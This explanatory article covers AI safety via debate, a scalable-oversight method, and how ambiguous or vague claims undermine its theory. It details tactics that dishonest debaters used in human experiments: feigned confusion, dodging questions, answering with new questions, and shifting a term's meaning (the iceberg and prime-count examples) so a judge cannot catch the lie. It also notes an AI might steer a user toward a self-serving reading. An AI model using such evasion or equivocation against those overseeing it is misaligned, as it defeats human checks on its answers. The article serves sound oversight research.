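# Vague and ambiguous claims in AI safety debates

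## What is a safety debate, and what does its theory assume about claims?

AI safety via debate is a proposed way to train AI systems on questions too hard for their human supervisors to answer. Two AI systems argue for rival answers, and a judge who knows less than either picks the winner. Each system gets its training reward from winning. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems whose work people cannot check directly.

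Mathematical work on the proposal gives conditions under which the honest side can always win. In that work, a claim is a string of symbols with one truth value. But people and language models debate in ordinary language, where a word like "flaw" can mean several things and a debater can wait to specify which until doing so helps their case. Researchers who staged debates between people encountered this mismatch in 2019, and it remains unresolved.

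### The game

In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following a simple instruction such as "choose whoever said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum: one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. After training, people can skip the debate and use the system's initial answer.

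Safety debate depends on the hope that, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical question to be tested in each setting. Where it holds, a debater trained for long enough should learn that honesty wins.

Their first example is a choice of holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may change their mind after every statement, and the debate stops when one side has nothing left to say that would change it again. The debaters follow a single thread of objection and reply instead of listing everything there is to say about Alaska and Bali, and a debater who abandons the thread (by switching to Hawaii, say) loses.

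"AI safety via debate" also reports a small experiment without language. Two search programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, an image classifier that saw only those pixels. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When both debaters had to name their digit before revealing anything, the honest one won 88.9% of six-pixel debates. When the liar didn't have to name a digit and won if the judge chose any wrong one, the honest debater won only 74.4%. The experiment measures how much a liar gains by not committing in advance, but it doesn't test unclear wording, because the meaning of a digit label stays the same throughout.

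### One path through a large argument

Counting primes, another of Irving and colleagues' examples, shows how a short exchange can tell a judge something about a long argument. In a scaled-down version, the question is how many primes there are from 1 to 16. The right answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. Under the rules, she must cut the range in half and give a count for each half, and Bob then picks the half he says is wrong.

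| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the halves | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 1–8: 4; 9–16: 3 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 9–12: 1; 13–16: 2 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 13–14: 1; 15–16: 1 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 15: 1; 16: 0 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge checks whether 15 is prime, finds that it is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. She could have moved the error elsewhere in the tree but not removed it, because her two halves must add up to the total she already gave. A false total therefore always leaves at least one false half for Bob to pick. The judge did four additions and tested one number out of sixteen. Each doubling of the range adds only one round, so a range of about a trillion numbers takes forty rounds.

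Making one subclaim of an argument the subject of the next round is called recursion. To find out which problems a weak judge can settle this way, Irving and colleagues replace the human with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, which roughly means that it does only quick checks. *H* takes a statement *q* and returns true or false. On its own, it can settle only easy problems. If one AI system can offer it a piece of evidence *x*, it can settle any problem whose solutions are quick to check, because the answer is yes if some *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*) true. With an opponent, the answer is yes if Alice has a move *x* that leads *H* to return true whatever reply *y* Bob makes. If the two alternate for more moves, up to a number polynomial in the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems that a computer can solve with a modest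 amount of memory, even if it needs an exponentially long time.

If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can only make quick checks can get the right answer to a question that might take longer than the lifetime of the universe to solve directly. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge need not read the whole exchange. For essentially the same class of problems, the number of bits the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the input size. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies. Human judges are not polynomial-time algorithms, and no real debater plays perfectly.

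### Where fixed meaning enters

*H* is a function, so it returns the same bit for a given sentence at the start of a debate and at the end. This causes no problem for a claim like "15 is prime".

The later theory keeps this feature and applies it to much less tidy questions. The original theorem gave both debaters unlimited computing power, so Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, sought results for honest debaters with limited computing power. They model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that takes a query string of length *l* and returns yes or no in a single step. In their simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of a long computation, including her predictions of what a person would say wherever it calls for human judgement. Bob names one step that he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step, asking a real person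 at most one question, however long the computation was.

The running example, which the 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains more fully, is a review of the research on whether caffeine improves learning in college students. A researcher writes a plan to search the literature, leave out any study with "clear methodological flaws", keep only randomised trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks, and then run the statistics. An AI system carries out the plan. Most of the instructions are close to mechanical, but deciding whether a flaw is clear takes human judgement, so that question goes to the oracle. The query is a string such as "study 14 contains a clear methodological flaw", and the oracle has an answer for that string.

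Other formal models take the same approach. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, start with vague questions, such as which restaurant to visit, and then represent a question as a text string with a fixed function that measures how far any answer is from the truth. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), where one side assigns probabilities to the other's subclaims, uses the same yes-or-no oracle for human judgement. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) say in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that all earlier theoretical work on debate treats human judgement as this kind of black box.

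Li and colleagues also write down the inference step exactly, which makes it easy to see what fixed meaning is doing there. Let *L*(*x*) be the correct answer to a claim *x*. Alice splits *x* into subclaims *y*₁, …, *y*_q and gives an answer *z*ᵢ to each. A rule *M*, which everyone accepts at the start, combines the answers, and it has to satisfy one condition:

*M*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = *L*(*x*) whenever *z*ᵢ = *L*(*y*ᵢ) for every *i*.

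So if Alice is wrong about *x*, and her answers to the subclaims combine to give her answer to *x*, at least one of those answers must be wrong, like the false half in the prime example. Bob therefore always has a wrong answer to challenge in this case.

But *L*(*y*₁) has two roles in this argument. It is what the judge will find if the debate ends at *y*₁, and it is also what supports *x*. Suppose *y*₁ can be read in two ways, one that is true but doesn't support *x*, and one that would support *x* but is false. A judge will find nothing wrong with *y*₁ by itself on the first reading, or with the step from *y*₁ to *x* on the second. The claim *x* can therefore be false without Bob having a false subclaim to point to. The proof is valid, but its premise fails here because *L* is no longer a function of the wording.

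The problem doesn't show up in mathematical examples, because mathematicians fix their terms by definition. Irving and colleagues imagine a judge who knows no category theory and faces an argument about free functors and left adjoints. If the debaters agree that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique, the judge can accept that the free functor is unique without understanding any of these words. The judge only needs "left adjoint" to mean the same thing at every step, and can't be sure of that with a phrase like "clear methodological flaw", which has no textbook definition. Irving and colleagues raise a similar concern in the 2018 paper, where they write that people routinely reason with complex concepts that nobody can formalise, and that the complexity results may not hold for informal reasoning.

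Li and colleagues build some tolerance for error into the theory, but it may not protect a debate from a shift in the meaning of a word. In their example, a claim counts as true if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, she must have misreported at least one sixth of all the papers, so Bob can draw a paper at random from her two thirds and catch a lie with probability at least (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4. A few misjudged papers will not overturn a majority of that size, but a shift in the meaning of "support" affects every paper at once. If "supports" means "is consistent with", nearly every paper Bob draws may pass, even though everyone accepted the majority rule thinking of papers that give real evidence for the claim.

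### A noisy judge and a shifting meaning

People disagree about what counts as a clear flaw, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not pretend otherwise. Their main theorem uses a stochastic oracle: to answer a query, pick a person at random and ask. Alice then has to predict a probability. If she says that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in study 14 and Bob disputes it, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4. "Close enough" is strict. With the constants in the proof, and a computation that does not magnify errors in the oracle, the judge works to a tolerance of 1/600 and needs about 20 million answers. (Those constants are there to make the proof go through; nobody is suggesting such a survey.)

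This accounts for a noisy judge but not for a claim whose meaning shifts, because each string has one probability that stays fixed for the whole debate. That probability cannot depend on which part of the argument is under attack, or on what a debater has just said the phrase meant. The figure of 3/4 also doesn't show why people disagree. They may all understand "clear flaw" the same way, with a quarter of them thinking the study is fine, or a quarter may be using a stricter sense of the phrase.

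In restating the model, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) specifies that the oracle's answers are also independent of one another, even when the same query is repeated. This independence helps with noise, because independent answers average out. It is the wrong property for handling meaning, though, because the person who judges one step need not read a phrase the same way as the person who judged the previous step.

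The theorem also has a robustness condition, which keeps small errors in the oracle's answers from having large effects. If the oracle is replaced by a slightly different one, the probability that the whole computation outputs yes must change by less than *K* times the largest change in any single answer's probability. But if a change of reading moves the share of people who see a clear flaw from 3/4 to 1/4, the largest change is 1/2, and even with *K* = 1 the condition lets the final probability change by almost 1/2. The theorem separates yes (above 2/3) from no (below 1/3) by a gap of only 1/3, so the verdict can flip. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave other models of fuzzy judgement as an open problem and mention fuzzy logic, in which truth comes in degrees. That would suit borderline cases, but a judge still wouldn't know which of two meanings a debater had in mind.

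The obvious fix is to state the intended meaning in the query. The 2018 paper already allows a question to be a sentence plus additional context, so the string could read "study 14 contains a clear methodological flaw, where a clear flaw is one that could reverse the result". The two readings then become different strings, and each can have its own answer. This makes the query longer, and in the 2024 protocol where the judge checks a single disputed step, the bound on the judge's time grows in proportion to *l*, the length of a query.

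Recursion can also make claims more ambiguous, because it saves the judge effort by cutting a small piece out of a large argument. In *Writeup*, their 2020 account of debates between people at OpenAI, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues observe that taking a piece out of its context is likely to create a good deal of ambiguity. Under their rules, the judge concentrates on the final round but can go back to earlier rounds to find out what the final claims mean. If every claim had to include everything its meaning depends on, the last claim could be nearly as long as the argument the judge was trying to avoid reading, and some meanings would not fit within the judge's reading limit.

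### Four ways for a claim to be unclear

The sentence "The café by the station is open late" can go wrong in four ways, which need different fixes.

The statement is ambiguous because it could mean that the café stays open into the evening or that it doesn't open until mid-morning. The speaker meant one of these, and asking them a single question will settle which.

Say it was the evening. The café shuts at half past eight, but it's unclear whether that counts as late, because "late" is vague. Asking the speaker what they meant doesn't help, because they probably had no cut-off in mind. Somebody has to choose one, such as nine o'clock, and the choice will be a little arbitrary.

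A claim can also be unclear because its context is missing. Two people talking outside a station on a Friday know which station and which day they mean. A stranger who reads their sentence on a card does not, though anyone who was there can supply the missing information.

The problem can also lie in the question being answered, which may be underspecified. Suppose the remark about the café was a reply to "Where should we go tonight?", and nobody had decided whether they wanted somewhere quiet or somewhere cheap. Even if every claim about the café is precise and true, the question has no single right answer, and going back over the conversation will not produce one.

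A debater can also mislead with claims that have none of these faults. Holland and colleagues study a debater who wins with accurate statements and chooses among them to convey something beyond the verdict, a strategy that more precise wording would not prevent.

The caffeine review has all four. "Clear" is vague. "Methodological flaw" is ambiguous between a fault in how the researchers designed a study and a fault in how they analysed the results. "The sample was too small" means little without the size of effect the study was designed to detect. "Improves learning" leaves open whether learning means exam marks or what students remember a year later. The researcher settled this last question in advance by keeping only trials that measure final exams after at least six weeks, but nobody made the plan's criterion about clear flaws more precise.

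The formal models handle some of these faults better than others. A stochastic oracle models vagueness reasonably well, since a borderline study gets a middling probability and the debaters can argue over the number. Missing context can be added to the query, which makes it longer, as already described. Ambiguity remains unless somebody notices it in time to write the intended reading into the query. The models can't handle an underspecified question, because it has no correct answer *L*(*x*) for the debate to find. Barnes and colleagues ran into this when choosing physics problems for their debates. Several problems looked promising until the team tried to construct dishonest arguments about them and found that the question had left something open and that there was a fairly reasonable case for a different answer.

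## How did debaters in human experiments avoid being pinned down?

In the second half of 2019, Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI ran debates in which people played the part of AI systems. They reasoned that a physicist whose pay depends on how good the answers look to a layperson will give lazy and wrong answers, and that an AI system that knows more physics than its human raters would learn to do the same. Rules that rewarded the physicist for honesty might also work for the AI system.

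One debater defended the correct answer and stayed honest throughout. The other defended a clearly worse answer by whatever means worked. The team settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that take careful thought about physical concepts but little mathematics. In one of them, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. (It stays the same. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, and the ice melts into that same weight of water. The air weighs almost nothing.)

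The team also tried questions about a text that the debaters could read in full while the judge saw only short quotations. The team preferred physics questions because they require the judge to follow unfamiliar and confusing concepts, which any useful form of debate will have to handle.

### Why the team set a 90% target

At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters (about 60 words) of free text. The plan was to show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and compare the accuracy of their verdicts with two baselines. The easier baseline was the workers' accuracy before reading anything. The harder one was their accuracy after reading a single explanation, which might argue for the right or wrong answer.

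The workers tended to rush, so the team worried about the quality of the data and switched to better judges, who could also talk to the debaters. These were smart, motivated people who spent about an hour on a debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably.

After this the team stopped comparing debate with baselines and set a fixed target that judges should identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time, taking at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. Everyone involved should also feel that the dishonest side was at a fundamental disadvantage. In theory, the honest side has this advantage, but Barnes and colleagues were no longer confident that it existed in practice. Beating a baseline wouldn't have settled this. They note that honest play is optimal as long as the judge prefers it to every dishonest strategy more than half the time. But a few people will try only a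 few dishonest strategies, and training might find better ones, so a narrow lead over the strategies they tried is weak evidence that honest play is optimal.

Testing against the fixed target was also much quicker. Suppose judges are right half the time without a debate and 60% of the time with one. An experimenter would need nearly 400 judgements of each kind to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. By contrast, if a format produced 90% correct verdicts, a set of ten debates would contain five or more wrong verdicts only about once in 600 sets. Ten debates can therefore be enough to reject a bad format, and the team wanted to do that quickly and move on to the next one.

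### Dodging a question about ice

Barnes and colleagues reproduce an exchange about floating ice that shows several tactics at once. After getting agreement on one point, the honest debater asked the opponent to imagine an iceberg that freezes unevenly, so that its density varies from place to place. The debater then asked whether the water level would still stay the same after the ice melted, no matter how the density varied.

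The dishonest debater replied by asking what "the density varying" meant and whether the overall density was supposed to stay constant. They then asked a new question, which was why the honest debater gave the same answer for two bergs with different densities. According to the team, the dishonest debater was only pretending not to understand in order to stall, and added the new question to try to gain control of the debate.

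The dishonest debater probably avoided answering because either answer would have weakened their case. An air bubble is an extreme case of varying density, since its density is almost zero, so saying yes would have come close to conceding that a bubble makes no difference. Saying no would have given the honest debater a false claim to attack. The request for clarification was irrelevant, because a floating iceberg displaces its own weight of water whatever its overall density. But a judge would have to know this to recognize the request as a dodge, and a judge who already knew it would have little need for the debate.

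The reply, which was about 240 characters long, also used up the honest debater's space. To get an answer, the honest debater now had 350 characters to explain what varying density meant, deal with the new question and ask the old one again.

### The other tactics, and what they did to the judge

The dishonest debater often ignored a question or a request to concentrate on one part of the argument. Under the 2018 proposal, a debater who does this should lose, just as one who switches to Hawaii loses a debate about Alaska and Bali. But in the free-text debates, judges found it hard to keep track of which questions and objections the debaters had dealt with, so a debater could often ignore them without being penalized.

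Debaters who pretend to be confused are harder to punish than those who stay silent, because their confusion can look like carefulness. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes described a related move in which the honest debater criticises the real flaw in an argument and the dishonest one pretends that the criticism was about something else. A judge who doesn't know the subject may not notice that the reply doesn't address the criticism.

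A debater could also object that a question wasn't specified well enough to answer. This is sometimes true, so a judge can't always treat it as a trick. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (December 2020) that their debaters were sometimes unsure what a physics problem was asking or what assumptions it allowed. They brought in a third person to rule on the wording of the problem without seeing the debate. This helps with the original problem, but nobody rules on the wording of questions that debaters ask each other during the debate.

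A debater who answers a question with a new one, as in the ice exchange, leaves each side waiting for the other to answer. The honest debater can complain that the first question is still open, but the dishonest debater can now say the same about the second. A judge who can't tell which question matters has little reason to side with either debater. The new question about the two bergs also wrongly implied that density mattered rather than weight.

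Dishonest debaters often took control of what Barnes and colleagues call the "narrative flow" and steered the debate away from the weak parts of their case. Some also controlled how the judge approached the problem. They broke it down in the wrong way, then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer within that breakdown. When the dishonest debater presented such a case well, the honest debater did worse if they could only attack it than if they were the one building an argument. The team therefore wanted each debater to make a positive case and attack the other's.

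When debaters used these tactics, they tended to repeat slightly different versions of their most persuasive points. The argument never narrowed to a claim small enough for the judge to check, although the theory depends on that narrowing.

Filan asked Barnes whether the problem was just that people find such arguments hard to follow. Barnes thought it went deeper. If two physicists discuss a problem you don't understand, and each says there is a flaw in the other's argument, close reading won't tell you which alleged flaw to look into. The debaters know, but they can't prove it in free text. The team therefore tried formats in which the debaters choose a specific claim to dispute. This exposed a different problem, because a debater could still change what the chosen claim meant.

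### What the team did not count

Barnes and colleagues don't report how often any of these tactics worked. They don't give the number of free-text debates or the share that ended in a wrong verdict, so readers can't tell from their work whether feigning confusion works better than staying silent, or whether either works better than a plain lie. They also don't say how often honest debaters ignored questions or asked for clarification, which a judge would need to know before treating either as a sign of dishonesty.

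The researchers were also looking for failures on purpose. Their ideal question was "the easiest thing that should work but doesn't", and they did most of the later testing among themselves because their formats still had many easily found faults. In one debate, about how far water squirts from two pipes, Barnes played both sides. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for this work and called it "fiddling around" with people who pretended to be the models. The work is good evidence that evasion can defeat an intelligent judge who has plenty of time, but almost no evidence of how often it would.

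The 2020 work had better controls on the judges. Barnes and Christiano found that people recruited through Positly, another online service, often judged badly, partly because they weren't paying attention. They added a screening test and accepted only people who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong. The second condition kept out anyone who might have solved the problems without the debaters' help.

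By then the researchers were mainly concerned with obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a flaw that neither debater can locate. They were less sure that these would help a dishonest debater much in a free-text debate, because the debater could already use ambiguity, change the subject or deliberately misread the opponent.

### Debates about a story the judge has not read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) again compared debate with a baseline. Its 19 participants all worked for New York University, and 12 of them were undergraduates from the university's debate team. Two debaters read a science-fiction story and defended rival answers to a question about it before a judge who hadn't read the story.

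Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so the judge knew they were word for word. After every round, the judge stated a probability for each answer, asked the debaters questions or made demands of them, and decided whether to accept a small penalty for another round. The baseline was consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single expert who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. The team also ran both formats with GPT-4 in place of the human experts.

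| Format | Sessions | Average rounds | Judge correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 2.7 | 84% |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 4.0 | 74% |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 3.8 | 78% |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 4.2 | 80% |

With human experts, the advantage of debate over consultancy is narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04). Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who did better when it defended the wrong answer than when it defended the right one.

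An accuracy of 84% would count as a failure by OpenAI's standard. But some of the questions had mistakes or were open to argument, and Michael and colleagues put the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%. Half of the judges were each right in at least 90% of their human debates.

### Evasion when the judge can ask for the text

Evasion did occur in these sessions, but judges could use quotations from the story to deal with it. In one consultancy, the judge was asked for the main benefit of becoming a "changeling", a person whose body is altered for life on another planet. The dishonest consultant argued for superhuman powers. When the judge asked for more of a quotation about the advantages of changeling bodies, the consultant supplied the first half of that sentence and said that the entire paragraph was about powers. The quotations had position numbers, so the judge could see where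 text was missing and kept asking for it. The missing text said that high pay had attracted few volunteers, so a law let convicts shorten their sentences by working as changelings. After many rounds, the judge chose the right answer, which was efficient labour and shorter prison sentences.

Michael and colleagues chose this transcript because it was interesting, and they say such success was unusual in consultancies. Still, it shows a judge asking for a missing passage, which the OpenAI judges couldn't do. A judge can see whether the passage has been supplied, but asking what "density" means only gets more words from the same debater.

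An opponent makes it easier for a judge to see past evasion. In another of the selected transcripts, a judge asked the dishonest debater for a whole passage about an arms deal, and the debater quoted a different part of the scene. When the judge asked again, the debater gave only part of the passage. The honest debater had quoted evidence that the seller later framed the buyers. The judge noted that the dishonest debater hadn't contested any of it, and gave the correct answer a probability of 99%. In a consultancy on the same question, with nobody to supply that evidence, the judge got the answer wrong.

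The participants also discussed tactics in feedback sessions. A dishonest consultant who was asked for evidence for the other answer could say that the story contained none. Seeming cooperative also helped, especially once the judge became suspicious. Judges were advised to ask for evidence *against* the other answer, which is harder to dismiss, and not to trust experts just because they engaged with questions.

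Before settling on this format, the team tried debates in which the judge couldn't speak. Much as in the free-text debates at OpenAI, debaters weren't sure whether they had already refuted a point, and opponents could bait them into arguing it repeatedly.

### What went wrong in the debates that judges got wrong

Michael and colleagues labelled the errors in every human session that ended in a wrong verdict, and one session could have several labels. Their percentages correspond to 24 debates and 25 consultancies. In 13 of the consultancies, the judge failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. This evasion was the most common source of error when the expert had no opponent.

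The evidence from debates is less clear. Five of the 24 debates have the label "lack of clash", meaning that a debater didn't respond to the other side, but the team lists this among the honest debater's errors. No label covers a dishonest debater who dodges a question. Some cases of this may be among the nine debates where the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side, or the six where the judge stopped after one round and so never saw whether the debaters could answer each other.

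Disputed wording played a small part. Two debates depended on slight differences in meaning. In four the judge misread the question, and in three the question was faulty. These make up at most nine of the 24 debates, or fewer if any overlap.

The scoring may have helped keep this number down, because it rewarded judges for picking the answer the question's author had marked correct. In a debate about two doctors' specialties, one debater began by showing that both available answers were wrong. An objection like that could have stalled a debate in OpenAI's experiments, but here the debaters went on to argue about what the author had probably been thinking, and the judge chose the marked answer. An AI system answering a real user would have no answer key to guess at. Michael and colleagues point out that it would have to find out what the user meant, and might manipulate the user into a reading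 that suits it.

### Why the two sets of debates came out differently

Michael and colleagues compare their debates with OpenAI's and stress that theirs included quoted evidence and let judges take part. Judge participation can't explain much by itself, since Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI had let judges talk to the debaters and the debates still failed. Quotations seem the more likely explanation. But Michael and colleagues also used questions that were easier to settle with a few facts, their debaters had competitive debating experience, and the OpenAI team had deliberately looked for cases that failed. Neither team varied these factors one at a time.

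The length of the debates may matter too. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns on the same set of reading questions didn't help judges. Michael and colleagues suggest that a debater who always expects another round is under more pressure not to lie. Expecting another round should also discourage debaters from dodging a question, because someone can ask it again. But the 2022 experiments also let judges skim the story for 90 seconds, so they may have paid less attention to the debaters.

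A newer experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), compared debate with consultancy on disputed factual claims. All five types of judge, both human and language model, reached more accurate verdicts with debate. The highest accuracy was 78.5%, from language models that played human personas known to the debaters. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether anyone avoided a question.

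Irving, the first author of the 2018 proposal, has written in online comments that a high standard for success distinguished the OpenAI experiments from some later ones. He wants more debate experiments with people, and considers later work on scalable oversight too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. Small samples also make evasion hard to study. Among 24 wrong verdicts, a tactic responsible for one in ten would appear two or three times, and would be recorded only if somebody had created a label for it.

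## How can a debater win by changing what a claim means?

A debater who shifts meanings decides what a claim meant according to which part of the argument is under attack. Unlike an evasive debater, who avoids definite answers, this debater will answer any question definitely and may even answer truthfully. Barnes and Christiano list shifting meanings and evasion as separate problems with separate remedies.

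### Two readings and two premises

Barnes and colleagues show that a debater can exploit one ambiguous word even in an argument about counting primes. A dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7), and supports this by saying that three primes lie between 0 and 5 and two lie between 5 and 10. Since the total is false, at least one of these counts should be false too, but both are correct if "between" includes the endpoints, because 5 is then counted twice.

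If X stands for the two counts and Y for the total, the argument has this form:

1. X.
2. X implies Y.
3. Therefore Y.

"Between 5 and 10" may or may not take in 5 itself, so X has more than one reading.

| Reading of "between" | Premise 1: the counts are right | Premise 2: the counts give a total of five |
|---|---|---|
| Both ranges include 5 | True (2, 3, 5 and 5, 7) | False, because 5 counts twice |
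| Only one range includes 5 | False, because one count is too high | True |

Every row contains a false entry, so no reading of "between" makes the argument sound. But every column contains a true entry, so when an honest debater challenges a single premise, the opponent can defend it with a reading that makes it true. If the honest debater disputes the counts, the opponent lists the primes, including 5 in both lists. If the honest debater disputes the addition, the opponent says that the ranges don't overlap.

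Barnes and colleagues don't think changing a claim's meaning has to be a problem when the claim has only two readings, since the honest debater can ask which one the opponent means. The problem was harder to handle in their physics debates.

### The iceberg and the overflowing tub

In one of these debates, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it floats in a tub of water. The debaters needed to talk about "the displacement due to the iceberg", meaning roughly what the iceberg pushes out of the way. Barnes and colleagues found that almost every word of the phrase could be read in several reasonable ways:

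- "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air inside it.
- "Due to" can refer to the space that ice takes up below the waterline, or to the water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside. The amount that the weight pushes aside is larger, because it includes the space taken up by air below the waterline.
- "Weight" can mean mass times gravity, or the force with which the iceberg presses down. The downward force is very slightly smaller, because the surrounding air holds the iceberg up a little.
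- "Displacement" can be displacement of water, of air, or of both.

These readings can be combined, which gives the phrase more than a dozen possible meanings, though some of them amount to the same thing.

The dishonest debater argued that the tub would overflow once the air got out, because the iceberg would float lower and its displacement would increase. The iceberg does float lower, but the tub doesn't overflow.

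Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that 900 grams of ice, with a volume of 1,000 cm³, surround a 200 cm³ air bubble that is entirely below the waterline, and that the tub is full to the brim. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, which here is 900 cm³, so 700 cm³ of ice and 200 cm³ of air are under water. Then the air leaks out and water from the tub replaces it. The ice alone must now displace the 900 cm³, so it sinks until another 200 cm³ of ice is under water. That ice takes up as much room as the air did, so the water level stays the same.

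| What "the iceberg" means | Displacement before the leak | Displacement after the leak | Does it increase? | Would an increase have to make the tub overflow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ice alone | 700 cm³ | 900 cm³ | Yes | No |
| The ice and the air inside it | 900 cm³ | 900 cm³ | No | Yes |

If the opponent disputes that the displacement increases, the debater talks about the ice left after the air has gone. If the opponent instead disputes that the water spills over, the debater talks about the whole object, including the air, which couldn't displace more water without raising the water level.

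Asking one question might not stop this. Suppose the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg" includes the air, and the opponent says yes. The opponent can still say later that the iceberg includes whatever is in its cavity. On this reading, the iceberg contains 200 cm³ of water after the leak, and its displacement increases from 900 cm³ to 1,100 cm³. Still, nothing spills, because the water in the cavity came from the tub.

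### What recursion adds

The honest debater wants the opponent to defend both premises at once, using the same meaning of the ambiguous term. In a free-text debate, they can at least try this by challenging both premises in a single turn. Recursion removed that option in OpenAI's structured debates, where each new round covered only one disputed objection to one part of the argument. By the time the dishonest debater had to explain what "displacement" meant, they knew which premise they had to defend and could ignore the rest of the argument. As a precaution, Barnes and colleagues even let the dishonest debater choose which disputed objection to pursue.

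Recursion also hides why a claim mattered. Suppose the final round is about whether the iceberg's displacement increases when the air escapes. Taken alone, this is a reasonable claim about the ice, and the debater can defend it with correct physics without mentioning the overflow. The judge can look back at earlier rounds to see what the claim was meant to support, but this won't seem worth doing unless the judge already suspects that something is wrong. Since whoever wins the final round wins the debate, a debater who is wrong about how much water spills can win by being right about the submerged ice.

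### Explaining the shift to the judge

Barnes and colleagues describe two ways for the honest debater to expose the contradiction. The debater can ask what the opponent means before deciding which premise to challenge, but this uses up space and gives the opponent a chance to evade the question. Or the debater can let the opponent settle on a reading and then explain to the judge that the rest of the argument fails under that reading.

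Barnes and colleagues draft such an explanation for the iceberg example. In it, the debater tells the judge that the opponent earlier used the claim to argue that water spills over, which would require the total displaced water to increase, but now defends only an increase for the ice. The draft is about 220 characters long, and their rules limited an entire argument, including its main claim and two to four supporting claims, to 250.

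That leaves no room to explain why the total and the ice's share of it differ. The judge has to remember what the claim was supposed to prove, notice that "displacement" now covers less than it did, and work out that more ice under water doesn't necessarily mean a higher water level. The opponent only has to make the short, true statement that the iceberg sank, so more of the ice is under water.

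According to Barnes and colleagues, a reply like this might sometimes work but didn't seem to work reliably. They don't say how often they tried it. They consider volume and displacement fairly easy for a judge to understand, and expect much more trouble with concepts that are new to the judge.

### How this differs from equivocation and the motte and bailey

Changing what a claim means is related to the old fallacy of equivocation. *Fallacies*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines equivocation as exploiting the ambiguity of a term that occurs at least twice in an argument, with a different meaning each time. In its example, someone argues that death is happiness because each is "the end of life". The phrase means the point where life stops when applied to death, but life's purpose when applied to happiness.

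Anyone who reads that argument has everything they need to find the fault. The iceberg debater, however, mentions displacement only once, and its two meanings come out in replies to two different attacks. A judge who sees the debate follow one of those attacks hears only one of the meanings. (Having the whole argument in view is no guarantee either. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, found that Llama-3.1-405B, an older language model, held out against equivocal arguments for a wrong answer only 29.4% of the time, although those arguments also contained invented facts.)

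*Ambiguity in a Dialectical Perspective* (2001), by the philosopher Jan Albert van Laar, gives a definition that fits the debate trick more closely, because it concerns what one person can get another to accept. By his definition, an argument equivocates if the opponent can accept its reasons on one reading and its step to the conclusion on another, but can't accept both on the same reading.

Barnes and colleagues compare the trick to the "motte and bailey". In *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, the philosopher Nicholas Shackel (2005) took this name from a type of medieval castle. Its owners live on the bailey, a pleasant but lightly defended stretch of land. Under serious attack they retreat to the motte, a dank stone tower on a mound, and they return to the bailey when the attackers give up. Shackel accused postmodernist writers of making exciting claims and retreating to dull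 ones whenever a critic pressed them.

In a later post on the Practical Ethics blog, Shackel explained that a motte and bailey is a body of doctrine, so it is strictly neither a fallacy nor an equivocation. The retreat doesn't usually depend on giving words a new meaning, and different people can defend the two parts. What happens in a debate is closer to what Shackel calls a "Troll's Truism", an ambiguous sentence with one reading that is trivially true and another that is exciting but false, where the true reading makes the false one seem credible. For example, "Morality is socially constructed" sounds radical until the speaker explains that "morality" meant only people's beliefs about right and wrong.

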